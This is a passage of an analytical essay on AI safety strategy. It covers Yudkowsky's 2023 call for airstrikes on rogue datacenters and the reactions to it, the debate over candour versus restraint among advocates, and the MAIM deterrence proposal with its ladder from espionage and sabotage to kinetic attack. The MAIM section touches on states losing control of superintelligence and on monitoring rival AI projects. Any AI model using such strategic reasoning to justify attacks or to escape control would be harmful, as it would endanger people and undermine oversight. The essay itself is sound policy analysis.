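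None of Ngo's examples of backlash involves force. He wrote that MIRI had pursued a kind of power too strange to set off most of these reactions, although it did lead some people to suspect that MIRI was a cult. A plan to disable rivals' hardware may therefore provoke less hostility than fundraising does while outsiders consider it fantasy, and much more once they think somebody could carry it out.

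Ngo also warned that people easily overrate the effect of publicity, and that avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself. His stated reason for recommending "legitimacy" was that legitimate work is less likely to look like a bid for power. That is mostly a reputational argument, whereas Critch's appeal to consent would apply even if nobody else knew.

Some readers objected to the source, arguing that Ngo's own employer was trying to acquire enormous power and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. Others doubted that AI safety groups seek power more than large environmental organisations do. Will Aldred, replying to Ngo, suggested that the community should become better at winning power struggles, which he admitted was uncooperative. A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thought its advice had proved almost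 irrelevant, because American politics will polarise any subject that becomes prominent enough, however cooperative its advocates are. If so, restraint would have earned less goodwill than Ngo hoped.

Ngo, who now works independently, has written that the AI safety community can't reliably improve the world until it becomes much better at handling adversarial dynamics. He thinks AGI companies heavily captured the field over the past decade, and that the field first needs to be willing to say plainly what those companies are doing.

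## How did the public and officials react to the 2023 call for airstrikes?

*TIME* published Yudkowsky's article on 29 March 2023, bringing a call for force to a large audience. He wanted governments, not an AI developer, to use that force.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter published that day by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought this was better than nothing but did not sign, because he believed they were asking for too little.

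He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and impose a worldwide compute limit that fell over the years, with no exemption for themselves or their militaries. He said he might exempt systems trained only on biology problems, but would drop that exemption if it complicated matters at all.

Yudkowsky's article became notorious for what he wrote about enforcement. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear countries were "willing to run some risk of nuclear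 exchange if that's what it takes" to make large training runs less likely.

In the 2023 call, Yudkowsky named the act he wanted and who should carry it out, whereas in 2021 he had protected himself by using an example he could disown. He later explained on Twitter that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. Orwell thought euphemism let brutal policies win support without anyone having to justify the brutality. Yudkowsky said he had been frank about the force his treaty could require so that honest opponents could argue it was too much. Fear of ridicule evidently did not stop him from openly proposing force this time, though force by a coalition of governments is also easier to defend than force by a company.

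### Did he call for nuclear strikes?

Vice wrongly told its readers that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching AI". In his clarification, he wrote that governments should be ready to destroy a dangerous data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He accepted the risk that the other country would use its weapons, but he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first and said that if he had meant a nuclear strike, he would have written so very clearly.

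He also argued for announcing the policy in advance. If Russia believed that a nuclear threat would protect its data center, but the allies were afraid enough of AI to bomb it anyway, both sides could end up in a war that neither expected. He blamed this kind of lack of clarity for both world wars.

Vice's headline that Yudkowsky considered nuclear war preferable to advanced AI is easier to defend, because he had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. When he quoted that sentence in his clarification, he replaced the ranking with an ellipsis. He answered the charge that he wanted a nuclear first strike, but he didn't withdraw the ranking. It makes sense to someone who believes, as he does, that the AI would kill everyone, but someone who doubts that sees only a man willing to risk nuclear war.

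### The legal objection

One reader of the republished article thought that the first treaty to authorise force against non-signatory states would be inflammatory and set a bad precedent. The reader knew of no existing treaty that did so, except collective defence pacts such as NATO, which allow force against a state that attacks a signatory first. Governments had not signed a treaty authorising such force even to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which many experts had expected to spread much further than they did.

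Yudkowsky agreed with the reader that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and he called his proposal extraordinary. He argued that a plan requiring every country's consent would be impossible, so a coalition had to be able to act without a country such as Russia. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. The reader replied that Israel had been right to attack but had broken international law, so the strike could not be a precedent for a lawful one.

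Another commenter added the example of Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria and thought that neither attack had led to war. Someone replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, which is not the situation Yudkowsky was asking governments to prepare for.

The objection leaves out the United Nations Security Council, which can authorise force against any state that threatens international peace. But Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, so the Council could not authorise a strike on any of them. Without the Council's approval, a coalition would have to claim self-defence against a data center that had not yet harmed anyone, which makes the strike's legitimacy open to objection.

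### How the press covered it

Vice was the most hostile of the outlets considered here. It presented the United States and China as the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centers, and noted that the Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon. Yudkowsky had wanted the two countries on the same side, but Vice called it "asinine" to hope that one nuclear superpower could persuade another to stop. It also argued that nuclear weapons exist now, whereas a superintelligence may never exist, and that AI already causes ordinary harm, such as when police use of facial recognition lands innocent Black people in jail.

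Some criticism addressed the proposal itself, but Vice also retold an old story in which Yudkowsky banned forum discussion of Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures anyone who did not help create it. The story has no bearing on whether states should enforce a compute limit, but retelling it probably hurt Yudkowsky's reputation by making him look ridiculous.

Futurism also mocked him. It described his plan as ending AI "militantly" and accused him of posturing about children, because he had written that he feared his partner's daughter would not grow up. It quoted the airstrike sentence but not the one about nuclear exchange. It concluded that the view of someone who had devoted his life to the subject "may be worth a listen". Business Insider led with his demand to "shut it all down" and called the article alarming. The airstrike passage therefore did not stop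 other outlets from reporting the main proposal.

### What happened at the White House

In *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means …*, Asher (2023) reported for The Independent that Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI development at the White House briefing on 30 March. The transcript kept by The American Presidency Project shows that nobody at the briefing mentioned airstrikes, data centers or nuclear war, although the question is easy to misremember as a reaction to the call for airstrikes.

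Doocy first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, answered that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released the previous October, already addressed several of their concerns. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to develop a common federal approach.

He then quoted an expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. He said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was, and she again referred to the comprehensive process. He also asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. She said the administration took the matter very seriously, and ended the exchange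 by thanking him for the drama.

The exchange shows a little about how one official handled the extinction claim, but nothing about what officials thought of the enforcement plan. Some of the laughter was clearly about Doocy's manner. Yudkowsky's supporters still counted the question as a success because it brought his claim into the briefing room within a day. One blogger who shared most of his concerns thought that boldness might have prompted the question, but admitted that nobody could tell which parts of the article were responsible.

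### Technology investors

The airstrikes did feature in the most prominent attack by an investor, a 7,000-word defence of AI that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in June 2023. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of the essay, reports that he called the AI safety movement an "apocalypse cult" with extreme beliefs about airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. The exact wording may be the summary's, but the accusation covers the whole movement, including people who had signed only the milder open letter.

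Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). His alarm that politicians were taking the danger seriously does not suggest that the airstrike passage had discredited the subject there. As an investor in technology companies, he also had reason to oppose a worldwide ban however it was enforced. The passage gave him a vivid example to use against the movement, but it probably did not turn him against it.

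Mike Solana, a writer who also worked in venture capital, said AI safety advocates were likely to get somebody killed. He also accused them of not believing their own claims, arguing that people who did would already be killing to stop AI. He was talking about violence by individuals, which Yudkowsky opposed. Such accusations predated the *TIME* article, so a critic who used the word "violence" in April 2023 was not necessarily reacting to it. On 10 February 2023, Yudkowsky had complained of a campaign to fabricate a story that alignment researchers advocate violence, and had said that he would support a treaty banning large training runs.

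### Safety advocates disagreed about the wording and the plan

Some advocates objected to the plan itself. One, who was frightened of AGI, thought that risking nuclear war made sense for someone who considered doom nearly certain, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. This critic supported treaties but would not bomb Chinese data centers. Another wrote that people who are much more confident of doom than other experts should be cautious about extreme actions, because they may still be wrong even after taking the disagreement into account. This second critic was less worried because Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which would also hear from other experts.

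Others accepted the plan but regretted the wording. The sympathetic blogger would have cut the two most quoted sentences and kept the demand for an international ban, with force as a last resort. One reader suggested writing "make it illegal" and letting readers imagine the enforcement. Another replied that the debate would then have stalled over why anyone should pass a law they could not enforce, and someone else would have had to bring up airstrikes.

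Some readers also objected to the article's argument and tone. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky never fully explained why an AI would want to kill everyone, and found it hard to blame readers who were unconvinced. One advocate sent the article to four friends outside the field to see if it alienated them. One friend could not see why an AI would kill people but trusted the experts enough to want a drastic slowdown. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought and its argument incomplete. These four friends do not represent the public, but their reactions suggest that some readers who disliked the article's tone could still support much of its aim.

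Foreign readers had other worries. A Russian disliked the discussion's repeated use of Russian data centers as the example target, and planned to change the country when translating it. A commenter writing from a Chinese perspective said that after America's restrictions on chip exports, the Chinese government would see any AI treaty as an attempt to keep China behind. Yudkowsky replied that few people in the United States had cared three years earlier either. These comments matter more to his plan than American mockery does, because a worldwide ban needs foreign governments to join.

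### Which costs can anyone show?

Nobody in the coverage and discussions described above named a meeting, grant, ally or vote that Yudkowsky or his colleagues had clearly lost. Two commenters predicted losses. One thought Yudkowsky must have known that he would be blacklisted and that the article would lose him opportunities for networking and funding. The other expected advocates to lose credibility with people who worried about AI but still wanted to use it to improve the world. The closest anyone came to reporting an actual loss was a comment that an unnamed AI company considered Yudkowsky a lunatic.

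The call for airstrikes may have harmed Yudkowsky's reputation in ways that are hard to detect. Funders seldom cite ridicule as the reason for rejecting an application, and policy groups that avoid the subject of force leave little evidence of doing so.

Gains are easier to document than costs. Later that year *TIME* profiled Yudkowsky and reported that he had given a TED talk and appeared on many podcasts, including one hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, so at least one elected official was willing to talk with him in public. But his interviews had begun in February, before the article, with the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless*, where he was surprised that people listened. Some of the later invitations might have come without the article. Jeff Bezos also began following him on Twitter within days of its publication, which one excited commenter took as a sign of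 investment to come.

In a poll from around that time, 46% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end human life on Earth, as were 60% of adults under 30, so the extinction claim was less marginal than the laughter at the White House might suggest. But these figures don't measure support for airstrikes, since a person can fear extinction and still oppose a compute limit, or support the limit and oppose bombing anyone who breaks it.

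No pollster appears to have isolated the article's effect, or to have asked Americans that spring whether they would support an airstrike on a foreign data center. Comparing polls from before and after 29 March would not help much, because the open letter appeared on the same day and OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and it helped bring AI safety to public attention, as *TIME* reported in a profile of Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute behind it.

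### Could an extreme proposal have helped the moderates?

One defender of the article argued that extreme "actions or talk" can make a cause more visible and increase support for its moderate groups. Researchers call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank might help moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

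Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, about 1,100 people read about an animal rights group. The researchers varied its agenda, which was either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. They also varied its tactics. In one version, activists held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In the other, they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. Their average support for this moderate group was:

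| First group's tactics | First group had a moderate agenda | First group had a radical agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.90 | 5.12 |
| Radical | 5.32 | 5.17 |

Overall, support for the moderate group was 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the others. In the second experiment, on the climate movement, the figures were 73.15 and 69.31 on a different scale. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. People who had read about radical tactics were also more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. A radical agenda, however, made no detectable difference to support for the moderate group in the first experiment (P = 0.717).

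Radical tactics lowered support for the radical group itself from 3.94 to 2.99, and a radical agenda lowered it from 4.46 to 2.53.

Yudkowsky's magazine article used a moderate tactic to promote a radical agenda. The figure for that combination in the table is 5.12, compared with 4.90 when both were moderate. With roughly 280 people in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The study therefore supports the claim about extreme actions better than the claim about extreme talk. If its results apply to this case at all, they suggest that the article lowered Yudkowsky's own standing and did little for groups with milder proposals.

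That conclusion depends on how readers understood Yudkowsky. Those who took his article as a call for violence may have reacted as study participants did to radical tactics, which included advocating violence. Even then, the benefit to moderates is doubtful. Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the group using them had a moderate agenda, but by only 0.05 when its agenda was radical. The evidence that these two effects differ is weak (P = 0.064), but Yudkowsky's case is closer to the one with the radical agenda.

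Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design may have made them more likely to find a benefit to moderates, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. They also noted that opponents may try to tie a movement's moderates to its radicals. Andreessen did this when he attributed the call for airstrikes to AI safety as a whole. The study's participants were members of the public, so a funder or official deciding whom to meet may react differently.

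At the White House briefing, Jean-Pierre gave the open letter a policy answer and laughed at MIRI's prediction. Doocy asked about the letter first, so her more serious answer to it cannot be an example of moderates gaining by comparison with MIRI.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one random group the article as *TIME* printed it and another group the same article without the sentences on airstrikes and nuclear risk, then ask both about a compute limit and about other AI safety groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about

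2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² ≈ 800

people in each group. That would measure what the two sentences did to public support, though not what they did to Yudkowsky's access to officials and funders.

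## Did fear of ridicule make policy groups avoid the subject of force?

There is little evidence of policy groups avoiding the subject of force, but in 2025 several people who knew such groups described the avoidance on LessWrong. They were discussing *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM. A LessWrong moderator had praised the paper for openly listing attacks on data centers among the ways to sabotage a rival, and commenters then discussed why other people in AI policy never mentioned such attacks.

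### The exchange about gaffes

One participant worked in Washington and had co-written a policy plan for superintelligence. He pointed out that national security officials had already said that blowing things up can be an acceptable response to a cyberattack. He was confused that people in AI policy seemed to rule out such responses without noticing, though he added that nobody should choose them lightly.

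The moderator answered that many people who work on extinction risk from AI are preoccupied with avoiding gaffes. In the moderator's view, they don't believe anyone rewards consistent honesty, so they try to locate the Overton window, shift it very gently, and stay in favour with whoever decides social standing. The moderator thought many of them would, if pressed, acknowledge that force is appropriate in many AI scenarios, but that they considered saying so needlessly risky.

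The Washington participant still didn't see why it was a gaffe. The people he dealt with would think it a gaffe to call something a major national security threat and then rule out ever using the military against it.

The moderator's explanation was that people had mocked Yudkowsky for the *TIME* article, and others assumed the same would happen to anyone who followed him. Some had tried to convince the moderator that Yudkowsky's mention of force was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, repeatedly citing Twitter threads and conversations in which opponents mocked it. The moderator accepted that there was "something real here" but thought these people misunderstood how public communication works.

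The account is second-hand, and the evidence those colleagues offered was weak. A thread of opponents mocking the article doesn't show that an official cancelled a meeting or a senator changed a vote. Those colleagues may also have been watching the wrong audience. If the Washington participant was right about his colleagues, a group that ruled out force to protect its standing on Twitter could lose standing at the Pentagon.

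A third participant corrected his comparison, noting that officials who accept force after a cyberattack are talking about retaliation, whereas Yudkowsky wanted governments to strike before a data center had done any harm. This participant thought Yudkowsky could have done better with national security readers by explaining how governments would reach an agreement, track the chips and detect a violation, and by saying more about the benefits of AI that the world would give up. Most people in government lack the time or inclination to assess an argument from first principles, so they need concrete evidence or expert opinion.

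The same participant then admitted that they and others had worried at the time that the article would look bad for "safety as a whole". By 2025 the worry had faded. People concerned about AI had become numerous and varied enough that Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and the protest group PauseAI could each act independently and tell listeners that they were not like the others. In retrospect, the participant thought effective altruists had been wrong to treat the community's reputation as a shared resource, because that led people to think they "should get vetoes over what each other do and say".

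This is better evidence than the moderator's, because it comes from someone who had felt the worry and now partly regretted it. It supports the claim that ridicule made some advocates cautious, at least for a while. But the participant also thought that Yudkowsky was too confident of doom, and that strategy looks very different to someone who puts the chance at 20% or even 50%. People with that view may not mention airstrikes because they don't want them, rather than because they fear ridicule.

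### How a majority can believe it is alone

The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating one's views under social pressure "preference falsification". The pressure can be as mild as a colleague's embarrassment. Because people judge what others think from what they say, each person who hides a view makes it look rarer and gives the next person more reason to hide it.

An invented example shows how this could happen with force. Ten policy groups work on AI. Eight of them privately think that governments should enforce a compute limit by force if everything else fails, and the other two disagree. Speaking openly is worth 3 points to each of the eight. Each expects critics to inflict 12 points of ridicule in total, divided equally among the groups that speak:

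| Groups that speak | Ridicule for each | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −9 |
| 2 | 6 | −3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| 8 | 1.5 | +1.5 |

All eight groups would be better off if they spoke together, but the first to speak alone would lose 9 points, so none speaks. Each then sees the other nine groups stay silent, as they would if none of them agreed with it. Silence is easy to mistake for disagreement, so all eight conclude that they are alone.

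One group speaking out regardless of ridicule would not be enough to change this, because a second group would still lose 3 points by joining it. Four groups would have to speak regardless before a fifth gained anything, and the remaining three would then follow quickly. An anonymous poll would show all ten groups that eight agree without exposing anyone to ridicule.

The groups also act on the ridicule they expect, which may be far more than they would get. If critics could inflict only 2 points, even a lone speaker would gain more than they lost, but nobody finds this out while everyone stays silent. Advocates who saw what happened to Yudkowsky in 2023 and assumed it would happen to them could have overestimated the risk. He had written about nuclear war in a magazine with a mass readership, whereas a sentence about last resorts in a policy paper might have attracted little notice.

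Nobody in the exchange cited a poll of the real groups, so it is unclear whether they resemble the eight in the example. MIRI (2024) claimed in its communications strategy that many people at more cautious organisations privately agreed with it but gave "the watered-down version of the message" in public. The full message was that AI is likely to kill everyone and that governments should shut down its development, which a person could privately accept while still opposing bombing anyone.

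Private agreement can be insincere too. *On Lies and Liars*, an essay on honesty in AI safety, warns against trusting the private statements of people who conceal their beliefs in public. People who tell different listeners different things often explain that they can't say something openly, which lets each listener feel like the one who hears the truth. An advocate might tell MIRI's staff that force will be necessary and tell a Senate aide that it is unthinkable, without believing either. MIRI and the moderator both favoured candour, so a cautious colleague would have found it easiest to express agreement to them.

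### Did funders add to the pressure?

The third participant in the LessWrong exchange thought reputation still mattered too much where funding was concerned, because so many groups depended on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. If a funder dislikes controversy, people who would otherwise ignore ridicule could have to be cautious to keep their jobs.

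Critics made that accusation in a separate discussion. One wrote that to receive a grant for work on the long-term future, an applicant had to be someone Open Philanthropy did not consider a public relations risk and who did not say strange or controversial things. According to this critic, Open Philanthropy would never state this condition because doing so would cause a scandal, and people who failed to take the hint would get less money. The critic called this speculation but was confident about the broad trend. The critic also had a stake in the matter, as the head of an organisation that reportedly could no longer get funding.

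That list also included MIRI, which Open Philanthropy had supported in 2017. Most of the other organisations on it, such as the Center for Applied Rationality, are not known for any proposal involving force, so MIRI's inclusion may not be due to the *TIME* article. The critic also gave other explanations, including Moskovitz's support for the Democratic Party and his wish to avoid right-wing associations. Another participant thought Open Philanthropy simply funded little technical safety work, since its website listed only two grantmakers for it.

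A second critic, who was more comfortable with political compromise, reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. This critic expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the messengers were too inexperienced and the possible harm too great. The critic conceded that the trade-off was real, because few people understood both AGI and policy, and that the blocking had become less severe. But the critic thought the caution had not achieved its aim, since Open Philanthropy had a poor reputation in many policy and press circles anyway.

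Both critics described pressure against controversy in general or against blunt talk of extinction, and neither described a grant lost for discussing force. The funders' own statements, as the critics and other participants reported them, were milder. Open Philanthropy announced that it was "withdrawing funding from some cause areas", which the first critic considered a misleading description of a blacklist, and Moskovitz has said that he wants more large donors to join him. Neither he nor Open Philanthropy appears to have publicly told grantees to keep quiet about airstrikes.

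Grantees may be cautious even if nobody tells them to be. In another dispute, senior scholars feared that Open Philanthropy would stop funding them because of some critical papers. Someone who asked them for evidence found their arguments unconvincing and said that personal experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. If that is right, the scholars feared a punishment that nobody intended, and the groups in the invented example might do the same.

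### The case for candour

MIRI's communications manager had been in the job for a year when MIRI published its strategy on 29 May 2024. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window, and build up credibility rather than use it up by being weird. She thought they meant well but declined the advice.

Her main reason was that milder language would not work. MIRI wanted major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, but policymakers ordinarily pass laws by trading concessions until a bill is weak enough for everyone to accept. She expected them to resist weakening this one only if they understood that the alternative was death for everyone, including their own children. She also thought audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was managing them. Many organisations were already taking the pragmatic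 approach, so one more would add little, and hardly anyone was being completely blunt.

MIRI still cared about its reputation under this policy. It accepted that people might discount its staff or stop inviting them "in the short term", but it wanted to stay known for straight talking. It hoped this would earn it trust later, when policymakers were more frightened and wanted to know who had been consistent. Whether that trust is worth the lost access depends on how much time is left, and a group that expects AGI within a few years may never benefit from it.

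Nate Soares of MIRI made a related argument about legislation in *A case for courage* (2025) and the discussion that followed it. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Soares observed that the bill barely alluded to extinction, and guessed that its drafters would have written it very differently if they had believed the whole world knew how reckless the race to superintelligence was. He suspected that such a mild bill had reinforced the idea that nobody could talk about extinction and be taken seriously. He thought it also provoked much of the opposition that caution is meant to avoid, because Republicans such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance saw it as an attempt to regulate a normal young industry.

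Soares allowed that the bill's wording might simply have reflected the wishes of Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced it. Nobody knows how a blunter bill would have fared, either, and one that warned of human extinction might have failed in its first committee. His example does show that a mildly worded bill can still provoke a strong reaction.

Others object to caution on moral grounds, as Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour did in a 2023 essay titled *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. The follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, defines a lie as a communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, so an omission can be a lie. One person who rejected the definition said, "I plan to keep continuing to not state my most relevant opinions in public", a first-hand admission of deliberate silence. The essay argues that researchers and developers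 would find it easier to coordinate against a race if their real opinions were common knowledge, meaning that everybody knew them and knew that others knew them. The eight groups in the invented example lack this common knowledge.

By 2026 Alfour had come to think that the cautious groups had also misread their audience. He wrote in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers and members of the public had never heard of superintelligence or the danger of extinction. He argued that policy organisations cared so much about respectability and the Overton window because they thought they had to persuade people, when nobody had yet told those people anything. He had an interest in this diagnosis, since he had devised a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI to inform them directly. The diagnosis is plausible for the danger itself, which legislators can hear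 about for the first time without prejudice, but less so for airstrikes, on which they already have opinions.

### The case for restraint

The advice that MIRI turned down is reasonable for a group whose influence depends on access. A researcher who helps a Senate office draft rules on chip exports needs to be invited back, and the office may stop inviting anyone whose name would embarrass it in the press. If governments end up adopting strict rules in small steps, the people who help with the early steps will matter more than those who were first to describe the final rules.

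A speaker also has little control over which sentence people repeat. In *bruce's Shortform*, the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce noted that *TIME*'s readers could interpret the passage on nuclear risk as advocating escalation, and would have been more careful with anything so politically charged. It is very hard to convince the general public that a training run is much more dangerous than a nuclear exchange. The user also asked which superpower Yudkowsky trusted to identify a rogue data center correctly, and feared a repeat of failed interventions abroad. Better wording could prevent the misreading but would not resolve the second worry, which is about who would have the power to order a strike.

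The need to build a coalition first is another reason for patience. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after the attack on Altman's house, suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of technical experts sounding the alarm before they had built a broad coalition that could channel people's fear and anger into politics. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. None of the strategists had proposed attacks by individuals, but Transformer's criticism applies to frank talk of extinction even when nobody mentions force, so it challenges MIRI's policy more than complaints about airstrikes do. One attack is weak evidence for this criticism, though, and an angry person can act alone whether or not a coalition exists.

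Some calls for restraint are objections to bluffing. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* criticises "window-stretching", in which campaigners demand more than they want so that a smaller demand looks moderate, and gives the slogan "defund the police" as an example. A commenter replied that some people who used the slogan meant it, and would have misled listeners about their beliefs by asking only for centrist reforms. Yudkowsky likewise meant what he wrote in his 2023 article, so a milder one would have represented his beliefs less accurately. His sincerity does not limit the backlash, because opponents can quote a sincere demand as easily as a tactical one.

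The third participant in the LessWrong exchange preferred a slower approach. Someone with Yudkowsky's views could test AI systems for dangerous abilities, use the results to convince technical experts, and then rely on their agreement to change policy. This would give officials the evidence they need without asking them to follow an abstract argument. The approach needs time, and the participant thought it more promising if AGI arrived around 2030 than in 2027.

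MIRI and the third participant both hoped for a division of labour, with some groups blunt and others diplomatic. This is honest only if the groups disagree. A diplomatic group that thinks force would be a mistake can say that it is not like MIRI and benefit from the contrast. If it privately agrees with MIRI, that claim is false, and the group could lose more trust through a leaked email than it would have lost by admitting its view early.

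### How much does candour require anyone to say about force?

A group can be frank about the danger without describing an airstrike. MIRI's strategy for blunt communication calls for a worldwide shutdown and for laws that governments will enforce, and does so without mentioning bombs or missiles. It also asks governments to prepare an "off-switch", the rules and controls they would need to halt dangerous AI development later. In January 2024, MIRI had described the policy in the *TIME* article as a moratorium backed by an agreement "with actual teeth", and was pleased with how the public had received the article.

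The definition in *On Lies and Liars* gives a workable test of when silence about force becomes misleading. A group that campaigns for safety testing or whistleblower protection has no reason to mention missiles, and its silence about them won't give its readers a false belief. But a group that proposes a worldwide ban misleads a senator if it believes the ban would sometimes require military action and lets the senator think sanctions would always be enough. It can avoid this by saying in one sentence that force might be necessary as a last resort, and it can leave the choice of target and weapon to military planners.

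People have also become much more open about the danger of AI, but not about using force to prevent it. In September 2026, the blog post *AI #185* described a "preference cascade" in which people were finally admitting that they thought AI might well kill everyone. It credited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with greatly accelerating the cascade. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, and the writer no longer thought it so crazy to imagine one passing. People could admit that they feared extinction, and even support a ban, without saying whether they would bomb a data center to enforce it.

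## Were strikes on data centers received differently when proposed as deterrence?

In March 2025, two years after Yudkowsky's article, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published a paper that lists physical attacks on data centers among the ways a state might stop a rival's AI project. The paper drew plenty of criticism, but most critics treated it as serious strategy and argued about whether the strategy would work.

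### How MAIM is supposed to work

The sequence starts when a state tries to get so far ahead in AI that its rivals could no longer resist it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Rivals have reason to fear this because the leading state could either use its superintelligence to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

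A rival that detects the project can threaten to sabotage it. If the threat fails, or if the rival prefers to act quietly, it has a range of measures, from mild to severe:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies learn what the project is doing and what they could target.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers disable equipment such as cooling systems, knowing that the victim will notice.
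4. **Kinetic attack.** Armed forces destroy the data center.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The rival threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that kinetic attacks are "likely unnecessary" because milder measures should be enough. Ideally, nobody would carry out any sabotage, because a government that expects its project to fail has little reason to start it.

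*Superintelligence Strategy* also advised governments to build large data centers away from cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war, which is also why the superpowers put missile silos away from cities during the Cold War. The advice makes sense only if somebody might really attack. Remote siting would also make an attack easier to order, which fits the rest of the plan, because MAIM depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable.

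Like Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and colleagues did not trust a treaty that was not backed by force, but they expected governments to threaten their rivals whether or not a treaty existed.

### Reception in the press

The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* called MAIM an "intriguing concept" and credited it to Schmidt alone. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* attributed it to "a group of leading AI experts". *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in the trade publication Maginative, was more alarmed, describing sabotage as "a drastic approach" and saying the AI arms race had become darker. Three articles are a small sample, but none resembles Vice's treatment of Yudkowsky.

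Some of the praise came from people close to the project. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, endorsed the strategy and urged policymakers to implement it. The blogger Zvi, who was more independent, agreed in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that governments need a realistic plan for superintelligence.

### Did the critics object to force or doubt that it would work?

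*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of MIRI, was the most detailed criticism, though MIRI published it in a series whose contributors speak only for themselves. Abecassis began by quoting Yudkowsky's sentence about destroying a rogue data center, and did not apologise for it. He also praised Hendrycks and colleagues for recognising that states won't sit by while a rival builds superintelligence.

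Abecassis tested MAIM against a list of conditions for successful deterrence. A state needs a red line that the other side must not cross, and it must be able to see when the other side crosses it. Its threat must be believable, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the other side would gain by crossing. He thought MAIM had trouble with all of these conditions. If the red line is fully automated AI research, rivals may learn of it too late to respond. Developers also approach it gradually, as each new model speeds up research a little more, so no single step would clearly justify an attack.

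Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis thought this was circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see one.

He also doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept progressing, but more slowly.

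Delay matters less as the prize grows. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points to a state, that a sabotaged project costs it 20, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. These numbers are invented. Racing is a bad bet only if

20*p* > 100(1 − *p*)

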